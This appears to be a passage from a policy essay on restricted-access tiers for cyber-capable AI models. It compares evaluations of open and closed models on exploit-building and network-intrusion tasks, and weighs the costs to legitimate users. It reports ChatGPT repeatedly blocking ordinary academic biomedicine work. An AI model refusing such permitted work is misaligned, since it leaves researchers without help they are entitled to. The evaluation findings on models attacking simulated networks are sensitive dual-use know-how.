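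OpenAI's published results are harder to attribute to a tier. It used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google fixed the one that OpenAI describes in detail. OpenAI also reports three critical flaws in a popular database and more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an intruder greater control. Its own researchers made these discoveries, and they would have had the model even if the company had not opened Daybreak to customers. Discoveries by approved outsiders would be better evidence. According to Help Net Security's November article on GPT-6 Cyber, the model found 81 flaws in Firefox that earlier AI testing had missed, and OpenAI says that security teams at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and at Cisco are using it.

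### How long the head start lasts

The benefit of early access shrinks when attackers can get an open-weight model that is nearly as good, since anyone can download such a model and run it outside the developer's control. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates how long such models take to appear.

AISI tested models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the simulated networks it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

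AISI put less weight on the network result because it came from fewer tests and the networks had no defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have overestimated the gap slightly. But it warned that open models might not match the big jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI did not forecast when an open model would be as strong as Mythos Preview, but its estimate would put that between August and November 2026.

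Evidence from late July supports AISI's caution. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, joined AISI in testing Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In a test of turning known V8 flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve the most serious result, running the attacker's own code, in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models achieved it in 20 on average. On a simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and the American models to step 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards stopped none of this. Moonshot has since released the model for download, according to TechInformed.

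The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers one explanation for why Kimi K3 could be strong in general but weak at building exploits. The US government has accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so the copied data would contain few answers to them. If this is right, the blocks on public models help lengthen the head start, and a copier with an approved account could shorten it. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because building exploits may simply be harder to learn.

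Later estimates of the gap between open and closed models differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index compiled by the research organisation Epoch AI and finds GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The evaluation company Vals found a much smaller gap when it had models break into two sets of simulated company networks. According to Mediafax, which relays a report by *Wired*, GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak access met about 81% of the objectives, while a DeepSeek model that anyone can download met 73%. In the harder scenario, where the model had to go through one company to reach another, GPT-6 Sol met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. Each DeepSeek attempt cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol.

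For a test like this, Daybreak Blue seems to offer an attacker little that a free download does not. But GPT-6 Sol is not OpenAI's strongest model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports an AISI test on a better-protected network with no deliberately built-in way to break in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The test still favoured the attacker, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI team responded to the intrusion, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, the best restricted models seem to have moved ahead again while the open models were catching up with last spring's restricted ones.

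So a developer can expect to give defenders a head start of about half a year, and perhaps more with its best model. In nearly that long, maintainers fixed 202 of the flaws in Anthropic's record. If that speed continues, open models will be able to find many of the same flaws before they are fixed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reached a calmer view after a wave of critical disclosures known as "Black October". He thinks behind-the-scenes work to patch the internet has sped up, and he takes reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that "the system" is working. He still expects the number of newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

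### What honest users give up

Delays matter because the head start is short. Even if Anthropic met its two-week target for reviewing a testing firm, the wait would use up more than a tenth of a four-month lead.

Freelancers lose most in biology, where OpenAI's programs admit only organisations, whereas in cybersecurity individuals can get the entry tier. In a forum thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a subscriber of about three years says that ChatGPT kept blocking ordinary academic work in biomedicine and pointed to Trusted Access as the remedy. The user had complained about the same problem a year earlier. One complaint cannot show how common this is, but the suggested remedy is unavailable to anyone whose university or employer won't apply.

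People in countries that a developer doesn't serve cannot apply. Some look for another way in, as the life scientists on the relay platform did, which makes them look guilty. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that researchers whom Anthropic cut off had also hidden the purpose of their work. A vaccine researcher in an unserved country would have had the same reason to hide their location, but less reason to disguise their research.

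Members also hand over sensitive information. Under Anthropic's retention rule, that can include descriptions of flaws a security team hasn't fixed. Individual Daybreak members give a government ID to an outside company, and a face scan too if the check includes a selfie. After a leak, a passport is much harder to replace than a password, and a face can't be replaced.

Honest applicants can fail the check, and with some products those from some groups fail more often than others. OpenAI's rules give a wrongly rejected researcher no way to have the result overruled. Members can also lose access after approval, as some did in August because of an error by OpenAI. A consultant who has promised a client work that depends on the tier is worse off losing access overnight than never having had it.

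Some defenders can avoid most of this burden. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a description of each flaw and a suggested repair, but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model. A company using Claude Security gets much of the benefit without each engineer having to prove their identity. However, a tester who has to show that a flaw can be exploited still needs direct access to the model, and Claude Security would also help someone who uploaded stolen code.

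### Who should choose the defenders

OpenAI leans towards wide access under rules that apply to everyone, with the aim of "democratizing access to frontier intelligence for defenders". For individuals, it relies on automatic checks of identity and account security. The argument for this is that no company is in a position to rank the world's defenders. A hospital's only administrator may need help more than a bank with 500 security staff, and a rule that asks only for proof of identity and a secure account treats them alike. Automatic checks are also fast and leave less room for favouritism than a reviewer's opinion. Their weakness is that they cover what is easy to check, and OpenAI itself abandons them for Daybreak Red.

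Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic began Glasswing by picking the organisations whose software matters to the most people, much as differential access recommends. That order makes sense with a head start of only about half a year, because a single fix to an operating system or browser protects millions of customers. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach by opening Mythos models to individuals.

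Critics object that when developers choose which defenders get access, they also give those companies an advantage over their competitors. Axios ran the headline "Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers". JPMorganChase is the only bank among the 13 companies in the Glasswing paper. Its competitors run the same kinds of systems and face the same attackers, but they had no published criteria to meet and no independent body to appeal to. The 40% estimate strengthens the complaint, because being left out matters more if the tier helps a lot. Developers can answer that somebody had to go first and that they have widened access every few months since. That answer is weaker for biology than for cybersecurity, because individuals still cannot get access to the biology tiers.

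Some people would rather have governments do the vetting, or at least set the rules, as Shevlane suggested in 2022. A government answers to voters and courts, and its intelligence services may know that a plausible research institute works for a hostile state, which a company's reviewers could hardly discover. The United States already takes part through Anthropic's top tier. That arrangement gives applicants few of the safeguards that usually come with official decisions, because the criteria are not public. It also makes a foreign bank's defences depend partly on American officials.

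Others fear government control more than they fear the companies. In *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), an essay published on another writer's blog, an anonymous biologist accuses Anthropic of spreading fear on the basis of poor research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to regulate AI, and the government responded with export controls. The biologist expects the same logic to block legitimate questions in biology. Since every technology can be used for harm, the biologist argues, Anthropic should have to show that biology with AI has an unusually bad balance of harm and benefit before anyone restricts it.

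Anthropic could reply that a pandemic would be an unusual kind of harm, and point to its tests of Fable 5. But it ran those tests itself, and outsiders have measured the refusals much more thoroughly than the danger supposed to justify them. A government that took over the vetting would need its own evidence about the danger, or it would be giving the companies' judgement the force of law.
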